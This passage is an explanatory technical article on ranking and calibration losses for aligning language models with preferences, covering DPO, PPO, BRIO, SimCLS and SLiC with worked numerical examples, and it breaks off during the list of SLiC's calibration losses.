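# Ranking and Calibration Losses for Preference Alignment: From SLiC and RRHF to Listwise Methods

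## How a language model's probabilities can rank responses

Ranking and calibration losses are training objectives that align a language model with human preferences by adjusting the probabilities it gives to whole responses. A developer collects several candidate responses to the same prompt, along with judgements from people or another model about which are better, and trains the language model until better candidates score higher than worse ones. The score is a function of the probability that the language model itself gives to the response, so the method doesn't need reinforcement learning, the older way of training on preferences.

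Researchers first applied such losses to text summarisation. In 2023 several groups proposed them as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT. Later work extended them to long lists of candidates, ties and rankings containing errors. The most similar method is direct preference optimization (DPO), also from 2023, which compares responses two at a time and is now the usual baseline.

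### Sequence log-probability

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens written so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step probabilities. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners take logarithms and add:

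$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\log p_1+\log p_2+\dots+\log p_T$$

Here x is the prompt, y a response of T tokens, π_θ the model with parameters θ, and p_t the probability that the model gives to token t after reading the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum of the tokens' log-probabilities is the sequence log-probability. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09 and sequence log-probability −2.41. Since no probability exceeds 1, adding a token can never raise the sum.

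Evaluators have long ranked answers by log-probability. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how they score multiple-choice questions without having the model write anything. They compare the log-probabilities of the possible answers and mark the question correct if the right answer has the highest. This comparison is straightforward when each answer is a single letter, but much less so when the answers are full responses of different lengths.

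Suppose a prompt has four candidate responses, A, B, C and D. Each has a quality label between 0 and 1, which may come from human raters or from a reward model (a model that scores responses). Each also has two log-probabilities, one under the model in training and one under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The numbers are made up.

| Candidate | Quality label | Length in tokens | Log-probability, model in training | Log-probability, reference model |
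|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 20 | −38 | −40 |
| B | 0.6 | 30 | −39 | −38 |
| C | 0.5 | 20 | −41 | −42 |
| D | 0.1 | 10 | −36 | −36 |

The model in training ranks D first by raw log-probability, followed by A, B and C. D has the lowest label of the four and ranks first only because it is short. Its sum has ten negative terms, while B's has thirty. The common remedy is length normalisation, which divides the sequence log-probability by the number of tokens or by a power of that number. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −1.9 for A, −1.3 for B, −2.05 for C and −3.6 for D. The order is now B, A, C, D, which matches the labels except that A and B are swapped.

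Neither order had much reason to match the labels, because ordinary training does not compare responses. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model by maximum likelihood, minimising the negative log-probability of a target response to each prompt. This is the pretraining loss applied to chosen examples. It raises the probability of the target and contains no term for responses the model should avoid. The model's ordering of other responses is a by-product, and a bland or evasive reply can score well because similar text was frequent in the training data.

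### Reward models and the probability of a preference

The missing information comes from comparisons. People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an ideal one, and a reward model turns their choices into numbers. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score r for a prompt and a response. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests:

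$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the chance that a judge prefers the first response. That chance is 73% if the first response scores 1 point higher than the second, and 50% if their scores are equal. Fitting the reward model by maximum likelihood means minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response people chose and y_l is the one they rejected. Each prediction depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes no prediction.

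The Plackett–Luce model extends this to a full ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on, each time with probability proportional to the exponential of the score. With the responses numbered from best to worst,

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

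If three responses have scores 2, 1 and 0, the first is chosen first with probability 0.67, and the second is then chosen over the third with probability 0.73. The probability of ranking them in that order is the product, 0.49, compared with one in six if all scores were equal. With two responses (K = 2), the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Rankings are useful because they yield more comparisons for each prompt a labeller reads. According to Lambert, OpenAI collected rankings of four to nine responses per prompt for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Pairs from the same prompt are highly correlated, though, and a reward model overfits if training treats them as independent examples. OpenAI therefore gave each pair less weight so that prompts with many responses did not dominate.

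### RLHF with PPO

RLHF uses the reward model to train the language model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, write its objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of responses sampled from the model in training. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far that model's probability distribution is from the reference model's. The constant β sets the strength of this penalty. Without it, the model could drift towards text on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

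Sampling a token is a discrete step, so ordinary gradient descent cannot pass through it. The standard solution is a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the four models PPO uses. The actor is the language model being trained. The critic, also in training, estimates from a partial response how much reward is still to come. The reward model and the reference model are frozen. The reward model scores only finished responses, but PPO needs a training signal for every token, so the last token receives the reward and earlier tokens receive only their share of the KL penalty. The critic's estimates then spread credit for the reward to the earlier tokens.

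PPO needs about twice as much memory as DPO. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives 18 bytes per parameter for a model in training and 2 for a frozen one. PPO uses two of each, so it needs 40 bytes per parameter, 2.22 times as much as supervised fine-tuning. For a model of 7 billion parameters, that is about 280 GB, compared with about 140 GB for DPO. This difference was a large part of the case for methods without reinforcement learning in 2023, but it has since shrunk. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several successors to PPO that drop the critic. One of them, GRPO, needs the same 140 GB as DPO, although it still has to generate several new responses to every prompt during training.

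### DPO and the reference-normalised score

DPO keeps the RLHF objective and removes the reward model and the sampling. Its loss for one pair of responses is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l),\qquad s_i=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

This is the reward-model loss with s in place of r. The reference-normalised score s is β times the change in a response's log-probability since training began.

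The score s = β log(π/π_ref) comes from the solution of the RLHF objective. When a model maximises reward minus penalty, shifting probability between responses can no longer increase the objective, so the reward minus s is the same for every response to a given prompt. A response's reward therefore equals its score plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This constant would take a great deal of computation to find, but it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on differences between rewards. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore fit the language model directly to the human comparisons as if it were a reward model. The same substitution in the Plackett–Luce formula extends DPO to whole rankings.

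With β = 0.5 the four candidates have scores of 1, −0.5, 0.5 and 0. A has gained two units of log-probability since training began, B has lost one, C has gained one and D has not moved. All three ways of scoring now stand side by side, with each candidate's rank in brackets:

| Candidate | Raw log-probability | Log-probability per token | Reference-normalised score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −38 (2nd) | −1.9 (2nd) | 1 (1st) |
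| B | −39 (3rd) | −1.3 (1st) | −0.5 (4th) |
| C | −41 (4th) | −2.05 (3rd) | 0.5 (2nd) |
| D | −36 (1st) | −3.6 (4th) | 0 (3rd) |

Each column orders the candidates differently, and none matches the label order of A, B, C, D. The choice of score therefore determines which pairs training corrects. On the raw scale, B already leads C by 2, in line with the labels, so a ranking loss changes that pair little. On the reference-normalised scale, B trails C by 1, which is the worst error in the list. For A and D, the raw order is wrong and the reference-normalised order is right. Among published methods, SLiC-HF ranks by raw log-probabilities, RRHF and PRO by length-normalised ones, and DPO by s.

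The reference-normalised score s measures how far training has moved a response's probability from its value under the reference model, not how likely the response is. Before training, s is zero for every response. After training, A has the highest s of the four responses, but the model still gives D about 7 times the probability of A, down from 55 times under the reference model. Whether this counts as success depends on the purpose of training. The KL penalty is meant to keep the model near its starting point, so a good response that was very unlikely at the start can receive a high reward and still rarely appear.

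For A over B, the difference in s is 1.5, the predicted chance that A wins is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. For B over C, the difference is −1, the predicted chance that B wins is 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. The gradient scales with the probability that the model assigns to the wrong outcome, which is 0.18 for the first pair and 0.73 for the second, so the second pair produces an update signal about four times as strong. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a version of the loss without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

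Because the constant cancels, the DPO loss can stay the same even when both responses become less likely. For example, if the log-probabilities of A and B both fell by 10, to −48 and −49, their scores would become −4 and −5.5, but the difference would still be 1.5 and the loss would not change. Lambert describes this as a known weakness and calls it preference displacement. In practice, DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, the rejected one more than the chosen one, and the lost probability must go to other text. How much harm this does is not well established.

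### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses

The same problem arose earlier in search engines, which have to order documents for a query. The field that studies it, learning to rank, sorts its losses into three kinds. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) applies this classification to language models by treating the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents.

A pointwise loss compares each candidate's score only with its own label. The simplest is the squared error, (ψ − s)², where ψ is the label and s is the score. According to *A Deep Look into Neural Ranking Models for Information Retrieval* (2019), pointwise training often produces scores that are meaningful as values. However, a small pointwise loss does not guarantee the right order. If candidates B and C have labels 0.6 and 0.5, scores of 0.54 and 0.55 put them in the wrong order with a total squared error of about 0.006,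 while scores of 0.9 and 0.2 put them in the right order with an error of 0.18.

A pairwise loss depends on the difference d between the score of the better response and that of the worse one. Two forms recur throughout the literature on preference training:

$$\text{hinge: }\max(0,\ \delta-d)\qquad\qquad \text{logistic: }\log\left(1+e^{-d}\right)$$

The hinge loss is zero once the better response leads by the margin δ, and it grows linearly as the lead falls below δ. SLiC, which brought the term "calibration" into this field, used this loss. The logistic loss is −log σ(d), where d is the better response's lead. It approaches zero as the lead grows but never reaches it. The logistic loss is also the Bradley–Terry loss, so DPO is a pairwise logistic loss on reference-normalised scores.

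| Lead of the better response, d | Hinge loss, margin 1 | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.31 |

A list of K candidates contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or six for the four candidates here. A pairwise method can train on all of them, giving each pair its own loss term regardless of how the other candidates rank. *PiRank* (2020), a paper on ranking losses for search, reports that pairwise methods generally do better than pointwise ones but still fall short on measures that depend on the full list.

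In a listwise loss, the term for one candidate depends jointly on the scores of other candidates. The simplest example is the negative logarithm of the Plackett–Luce probability, where the term for ranking B second contains the scores of B, C and D. A loss can be listwise even if its formula is a sum over pairs. LambdaRank, from the search literature, weights each pair by how much swapping the two would change the quality of the whole ranking, so it counts as listwise.

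Many of these losses use only the order of the labels. They treat labels of 0.9 and 0.1 the same as labels of 0.6 and 0.5, although the order of the second pair could easily be a labelling error. One of the main differences among later methods is how much they gain by using the size of the gap.

### Calibration of order and calibration of confidence

In sequence likelihood calibration, a model is calibrated if it assigns higher sequence probabilities to better responses. Calibration more often refers to confidence, so that a forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. A model can rank responses correctly even if its stated certainty doesn't match its accuracy.

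Ranking and calibration are separate properties. Doubling every s in the example keeps the order the same but raises the predicted chance that A beats B from 0.82 to 0.95, and at most one of these figures can match the share of people who prefer A. Conversely, if the two responses in each pair appear in random order, a judge who always gives the first a 50% chance of winning is calibrated but doesn't rank the responses.

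Suppose many people compare the same two responses and 80% choose the first. The logistic loss is lowest at a lead of 1.39, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts back to 80%. With a 60–40 split, the best lead is 0.41. The hinge loss with margin 1 is lowest at a lead of exactly 1 in both cases, so the fitted lead shows which response the majority prefers but not how large the majority is. The logistic loss captures the size of the majority only when it is fitted to conflicting judgements. Most preference data contain only one judgement per pair, and if the model can satisfy all of them at once, the logistic loss keeps falling as the leads grow, and the predicted probabilities move towards 0 and 1.

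## Ranking losses in summarisation and translation, up to BRIO in 2022

Researchers in machine translation and text summarisation worked on the ranking problem for more than a decade before the methods of 2023. A training example in these fields usually pairs an input with one human-written output, called the reference translation or reference summary, which is unrelated to the reference model. A model with a maximum likelihood loss of zero would assign zero probability to every other output, whether a good paraphrase or nonsense, so the loss does not rank those outputs.

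### Exposure bias

The order matters because a model rarely reproduces the reference word for word. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) described a problem they called exposure bias. During training, the model predicts each word from the correct preceding words, but in use it predicts each word from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. One mistake can leave it continuing a text unlike anything in its training data, and errors then accumulate.

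An early remedy fed the model some of its own predictions during training but kept the reference's next word as the target. Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that if the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has generated "I took a walk", the next target is "walk" again. They scored whole outputs and minimised the negative expected reward, −E[r(y)], where the reward r was the metric used at test time. Their method started with ordinary likelihood training and moved gradually to reinforcement learning, estimating the expectation from one sampled output at a time. Such estimates are noisy, which is one reason later researchers looked for alternatives to reinforcement learning.

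Exposure bias makes the missing order more costly, because a model that has left the reference has to choose among imperfect continuations.

### Wide beams and worse outputs

Beam search made the fault easy to measure. This decoding method extends several partial outputs at each step and keeps the most probable ones. The number it keeps is the beam width. A wider beam explores more outputs, so it usually finds more probable ones. If probability tracked quality, widening the beam would usually improve the text too.

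In neural machine translation, widening the beam often lowered quality. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) reports that this commonly happened at widths above 5, while *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reports that the best width was 30 to 50 in most cases and that quality declined beyond that. The main cause was that wider beams found shorter translations. Another was that they produced more copies of the source. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that the share of English–French outputs that copied the English source rose from 2.6% at width 1 to 3.5% at width 20. A copy could have a high probability overall, but a narrow beam usually discarded it because its first word was unlikely.

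The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) gives a typical case, in which a model scored "Ihr Mann ist ein ehemaliger Stadtrat" ("Her husband is a former councillor") above a longer version that kept the husband's affiliation with the Tory party. The search correctly found the output the model scored highest. The error was in the scoring, and a narrow beam only hid it.

### Pairwise tuning in machine translation

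Before neural translation, statistical systems scored each candidate translation y by a weighted sum, w · x(y), where x(y) is a list of numerical features of y and w is their weights. Developers tuned the weights on an n-best list, the n highest-scoring candidates for each sentence. The standard algorithm, minimum error rate training (MERT), used a loss that depended only on the system's top choice for each sentence. This loss was the gap in quality between those choices and the best available candidates.

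Hopkins and May (2011), in *Tuning as Ranking*, trained on the order of the list instead. For each pair of candidates, the better one should have the higher score. Because the score is linear, this condition becomes

$$w\cdot\big(x(y_i)-x(y_j)\big)>0\quad\text{whenever } y_i \text{ is better than } y_j$$

which is an ordinary classification problem on the difference between two feature lists. In their example, "he goes not" has features (2, 4) and the worse translation "she not go" has features (6, 1), so the training data gain the vector (−4, 3) with a positive label. Any standard linear classifier can then find the weights. With a logistic classifier, the loss is the pairwise logistic loss that DPO uses, applied to a much simpler score.

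Hopkins and May called their method pairwise ranking optimization (PRO), an abbreviation it shares with an unrelated method from 2023. They sampled 5,000 pairs per sentence, discarded those whose quality differed by less than 0.05, and kept the 50 with the largest gaps. They wanted to separate good translations from bad ones, so small differences mattered little. In a synthetic test, the method recovered known weights almost perfectly with up to 1,000 features, while MERT failed as the number grew. On real translation, the two performed about equally with about 15 to 19 features, but the pairwise method also worked with more than 6,000. Dreyer and Dong (2015), in *APRO*, later replaced the sampled pairs with all pairs in the list, so that repeated runs gave the same result.

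### Minimum-risk training and other sequence losses

A neural model's score is not a weighted sum of a few features, so training has to change the network itself. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, minimised the expected cost of the model's own outputs. Since nobody can enumerate every possible translation, they used a sample of up to 100 per sentence. In the basic form, with K candidates,

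$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{risk}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}q_i\,c_i,\qquad q_i=\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j}$$

Here c_i is the cost of candidate i, such as 1 minus its score on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation. The weight q_i is the candidate's share of the total probability the model gives to the list. The cost need not be differentiable, so any metric can be used. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) uses the same loss to train translation systems directly on automatic metrics, in order to study those metrics.

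For the four candidates A to D from the previous section, let the cost be 1 minus the quality label and p_i the exponential of the log-probability per token. The shares are then 26% for A, 47% for B, 22% for C and 5% for D, which gives an average cost, or risk, of 0.37. Training raises the share of candidates whose cost is below this average, here only A, and lowers the others. The risk reaches its minimum of 0.1 when A has the entire share, and the order of B, C and D then has no effect on the loss.

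Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, compared this loss with several others used for older linear models. They combined each with the usual token-level likelihood loss, trained with 16 candidates per sentence, and tested on German–English translation.

| Loss | What it does with the candidates | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood with label smoothing | Uses only the reference | 32.23 |
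| Sequence likelihood | Raises the best candidate's share of probability | 32.68 |
| Expected risk | Lowers the average cost | 32.84 |
| Max-margin | Makes the best candidate lead the model's top choice | 32.55 |
| Multi-margin | Makes the best candidate lead every other one | 32.59 |
| Softmax-margin | As sequence likelihood, with costly candidates penalised more | 32.71 |

Label smoothing, in the first row, moves a little of the target probability to other words to make the model less certain. All five sequence losses beat it, but by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, and which one was used mattered less than using one at all.

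Two of their other findings recur in preference training. With five candidates, mixing risk with the token loss scored 32.85, compared with 32.45 for risk alone. Generating new candidates throughout training scored 32.85, compared with 32.44 for a fixed set, but training on the fixed set processed data 26 times faster.

Edunov and colleagues also warned against adding the reference translation to the candidate list, a practice Shen and colleagues had used. When Edunov and colleagues tried it, the model could learn to give low probability to nearly everything while keeping the reference slightly more probable.

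### SimCLS and the separate reranker

Another approach left the generator alone and trained a second model to choose among its outputs. Liu and Liu (2021), in *SimCLS*, generated 16 candidate summaries per article with BART, a pretrained text-generation model. A second network, RoBERTa, encoded the article and each summary separately and scored the summary by the similarity of the two encodings. With candidates numbered from best to worst and h as this score, the training loss was

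$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i\max\big(0,\ h(y_i)-h(y^*)\big)+\sum_i\sum_{j>i}\max\big(0,\ h(y_j)-h(y_i)+(j-i)\lambda\big)$$

The first sum penalises any candidate that scores above the reference summary y*. The second is a hinge loss over all pairs of candidates, with a margin that grows with the difference in their ranks. Liu and Liu ranked the candidates by ROUGE, the standard summarisation metric, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with its reference.

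On CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with their highlights, reranking raised ROUGE-1 from BART's 44.39 to 46.67. Always picking the best of the 16 candidates would have given 54.36, and always picking the worst would have given 33.17. BART could therefore already write much better summaries than the ones it ranked first, and the reranker captured under a quarter of the available gain. On XSum, a dataset of one-sentence BBC summaries, the gain was only half a point. The method also requires 16 candidates and a second model for each summary.

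### BRIO

Liu et al. (2022), in *BRIO*, moved the ranking loss into the generator. They first measured how well BART ranked its own outputs, using the best and worst candidates by ROUGE for each CNN/DailyMail article. BART gave the better candidate a higher probability 54.80% of the time, close to the 50% expected from chance, even though the best and worst candidates were about 20 ROUGE-1 points apart on average. After BRIO training, the figure was 79.63%.

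The method replaces the target that likelihood training assumes. Ordinary training aims for a distribution with all its probability on the reference summary, which the paper calls deterministic. BRIO's non-deterministic target reserves a small share ε for the candidates and requires that better candidates receive more of it:

$$p(y^*\mid x)=1-\epsilon,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{K}p(y_i\mid x)=\epsilon,\qquad p(y_i\mid x)>p(y_j\mid x)\ \text{ if } M(y_i)>M(y_j)$$

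M is the quality measure, by default ROUGE against the reference summary. The target fixes the order of the candidates but not their individual probabilities, so a ranking loss is enough to train towards it.

The candidates come from diverse beam search, which splits the beam into groups and penalises similarity between them. Liu and colleagues generated 16 per article from the model before training, using BART for CNN/DailyMail and a similar model, PEGASUS, for XSum. The ranking loss, which they call contrastive, is the second half of the SimCLS loss with the generator's own score in place of RoBERTa's:

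$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ctr}}=\sum_i\sum_{j>i}\max\big(0,\ f(y_j)-f(y_i)+(j-i)\lambda\big),\qquad f(y)=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|^{\alpha}}$$

The score f is the length-normalised log-probability. BRIO sets α to 2.0 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.6 on XSum, the same length penalties that the original models used in beam search.

With α = 1 (full length normalisation) and λ = 0.1, candidates A, B, C and D score −1.9, −1.3, −2.05 and −3.6 respectively.

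| Pair, better candidate first | Current lead | Required lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| A, C | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| A, D | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B, C | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B, D | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C, D | 1.55 | 0.1 | 0 |

The total is 0.75. Most of it comes from A and B, which are in the wrong order. A and C are in the right order but too close together. Training on this loss raises A's score and lowers those of B and C. It does not act on D, although D has the highest raw probability. With no length normalisation (α = 0), the loss would be 10.6, and all of it would come from the three pairs that contain D.

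Like many ranking losses, BRIO's ignores the size of the quality gap between candidates, so it requires the same margin between every two adjacent candidates in the ranking. Later methods handled the margin differently, and RRHF removed it. It is also unclear how much comparing every pair of candidates helps. In *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman et al., 2022), BRIO's loss improved ROUGE by 3.49% over a fine-tuned model, while a hinge loss on randomly sampled pairs improved it by 4.27%.

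### The cross-entropy term

BRIO's full loss adds the ordinary likelihood loss on the reference summary, also called cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{xent}}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ctr}}$$

Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on the ranking loss alone could no longer generate summaries, though it could still rerank summaries from another model. The ranking loss depends only on differences between scores, so if the scores of A, B, C and D all fell by 1, the loss would still be 0.75. But A's log-probability per token would fall from −1.9 to −2.9, and the probability of its typical token would fall from about 0.15 to 0.06. The lost probability would go to other tokens, and the ranking loss does not control which ones.

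The model generates one token at a time, so it can fail as soon as a bad token becomes the most probable. The cross-entropy term prevents this by keeping the reference summary's tokens likely at every step. DPO's preference displacement also comes from a loss that depends only on differences in log-probability.

How much cross-entropy a model needs is an empirical matter. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 changed with the weight γ as follows:

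| γ | 0 (BART) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Ranking loss only, as reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 44.29 | 45.08 | 46.01 | 47.22 | 47.78 | 46.83 | 47.28 |

Even at γ = 1,000, the small remaining influence of cross-entropy was enough for the model to write summaries that scored above BART's. The collapse may also depend on the training set-up, since Zhao and colleagues still gained 3.48% when they calibrated models without a cross-entropy term.

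### What BRIO improved

The best setting, γ = 100, raised ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail from 44.29 to 47.78, which was better than the SimCLS result of 46.67 and didn't require a second model. The score rose from 47.46 to 49.07 on XSum and from 55.78 to 57.75 on a set of New York Times articles.

Training also reversed the effect of wide beams. ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail moved in opposite directions for the two models as the beam grew:

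| Beam width | 4 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 44.29 | 43.83 | 43.53 | 43.06 | 42.79 |
| BRIO | 47.78 | 47.98 | 48.07 | 48.18 | 48.23 |

This is good evidence that the ranking itself improved, because a wider beam helps only if the more probable outputs are also better. But the improvement was partial. Across all 16 of a model's own candidates, the rank correlation between probability and ROUGE rose from 0.05 to 0.18, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The 79.63% accuracy came from comparing the best candidate with the worst, which is much easier.

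Liu and colleagues also measured how well calibrated the model's confidence was. On CNN/DailyMail, the average gap between its confidence in its tokens and their accuracy fell from 0.41 to 0.27, so both kinds of calibration improved.

A model trained on a metric may exploit the metric's flaws. As a check, BRIO also reports results for a version trained on candidates ordered by BERTScore, which uses a neural network to measure similarity of meaning. That version reached a ROUGE-1 of 47.53, so the gain did not depend on ranking by ROUGE. But both metrics compare a summary with the same reference, so neither would detect a fault in the reference.

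### Other rankers in BRIO's loss

Lee, Goka and Ko (2025), in *BRIDO*, found such a fault. The CNN/DailyMail references are highlights that accompany each article, and they often contain facts that the article does not. In a test that generates questions from a summary and checks the answers against the article, BART scored 80.6, BRIO 65.9 and the references 48.6. The test favours summaries that copy from the article, as BART's tend to, which explains part of the gap. Even so, BRIO had moved towards its references, including their errors.

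BRIDO keeps BRIO's losses but changes how candidates are ranked. It scores each candidate mainly by its ROUGE overlap with the other candidates, assuming that invented facts vary from one candidate to the next while correct ones recur. In the best version, the reference summary counted as much as all the other candidates together, and the margin grew with the difference in score instead of the difference in rank. Factual consistency, as rated by GPT-4, rose from 3.68 to 3.91 out of 5 on XSum and from 4.45 to 4.62 on CNN/DailyMail. ROUGE-1 against the references fell by more than a point on both. Lee and colleagues chose their settings by the same GPT-4 ratings and ran no human evaluation, so the gain is tentative.

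By 2026 researchers were using BRIO's loss to train small summarisation models on the outputs of large ones. In *SCURank*, Wang, Lin and Kao (2026) collected nine large language models' summaries of 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles. They split each summary into short standalone facts, grouped equivalent facts across summaries, and gave each fact more weight the more often it appeared. A summary's score was the total weight of its facts divided by the square root of its length.

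They preferred this to GPTRank, which asks a language model to rank the summaries directly, because GPTRank's answers depended heavily on the order in which the summaries appeared. When they shuffled the summaries, agreement between repeated GPTRank runs fell from 96.4 to 3.0, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Their own method scored 84.6.

Whether the ranking loss helped depended on the ranker. On 54 test articles with human-written references, a small model trained by likelihood alone on the nine models' summaries reached a ROUGE-1 of 43.8. Adding BRIO's loss gave 43.2 with ROUGE as the ranker, 43.8 with GPTRank and 44.8 with SCURank. On XSum, SCURank's ROUGE-1 was only slightly higher than that of likelihood alone, at 45.4 against 45.3, but it also led on five other automatic measures. The ranking loss helped more when all the candidates came from a single model. Likelihood alone then scored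 42.3, and every ranker that Wang and colleagues tried gave a higher score, with SCURank at 44.3. Their human raters preferred SCURank's summaries to GPTRank's on both datasets, but did not compare either with the model trained by likelihood alone.

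## Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), October 2022

Later in 2022, Zhao and colleagues at Google Research turned the idea behind BRIO into a separate training stage, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which follows pretraining and fine-tuning. They compared BRIO's loss with three others and dropped the external metric that BRIO used to rank candidates.

Zhao and colleagues note that if a dataset had many targets per input, the targets' relative frequencies would provide a ranking, but most datasets have only one. Models trained to maximize likelihood therefore rank their own outputs poorly, as the BRIO experiments had shown.

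Newer models still have this problem. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, drew 32 responses per prompt from Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters and checked whether the more probable responses to a prompt were more often correct. The correlation averaged about zero on five of six benchmarks and was positive on average only for a set of mathematics problems. Across different prompts, higher probability did usually go with correctness, so a model's probabilities are some guide to which questions it can answer but little help in choosing among its answers to the same question.

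### The procedure

SLiC has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on inputs and reference outputs by maximum likelihood.
2. Generate m candidates for every training input with the fine-tuned model. Most experiments used 15 candidates from beam search.
3. Score each candidate by its similarity to the reference output.
4. Continue training from the fine-tuned weights on a calibration loss plus a regulariser, which keeps the model close to its starting point.

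The loss in the last step is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cal}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}$$

where λ is the weight of the regulariser. The model generates candidates only once, before calibration begins, so SLiC avoids the repeated generation that makes reinforcement learning expensive.

### Similarity in the model's own states

BRIO ranked candidates by ROUGE and then reported ROUGE. Zhao and colleagues wanted to avoid training directly on the metric they would report, so they measured similarity inside the model. PEGASUS, the model they used, has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. For each output token the decoder computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the token in context. SLiC compares the hidden states of a candidate ŷ with those of the reference ȳ:

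$$\mathrm{sim}(\hat y)=\sum_{n\in\{1,2,4,8\}}\frac{2P_nR_n}{P_n+R_n}$$

$$P_n=\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_i\max_j\cos\big(\hat e_{i:i+n},\bar e_{j:j+n}\big),\qquad R_n=\frac{1}{|\bar y|}\sum_j\max_i\cos\big(\hat e_{i:i+n},\bar e_{j:j+n}\big)$$

Here ê and ē are the hidden states of the candidate and the reference, and n is the span length in tokens. The precision P_n is the average similarity between each candidate span and the reference span most similar to it. The recall R_n is the same average with the candidate and reference swapped. Each term of the first sum is an F-measure, which is high only if both precision and recall are high.

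Suppose a candidate has three tokens whose best matches have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the reference has two tokens whose best matches have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8. For n = 1, the precision is 0.70, the recall is 0.85 and the F-measure is 0.77. The candidate's third token lowers the score because no reference token matches it closely. Longer spans make the score sensitive to word order.

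The calculation needs no second model and adds little computing time. It also takes account of the input, because the hidden states depend on it, whereas ROUGE compares only the two output texts.

### Four calibration losses

Zhao and colleagues chose four losses to answer two questions: whether the size of the difference in similarity matters, and whether comparing a whole list is better than comparing pairs. With y₊ as the more similar candidate of a pair, y₋ as the less similar one, and the candidates in a list numbered from best to worst, the losses are

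$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}}=\max\big(0,\ \delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{margin}}=\max\big(0,\ \delta\,[\mathrm{sim}(y_+)-\mathrm{sim}(y_-)]-\log\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{list\ rank}}=\sum_{i<j}\max\big(0,\ \delta(j-i)-\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)\big)$$

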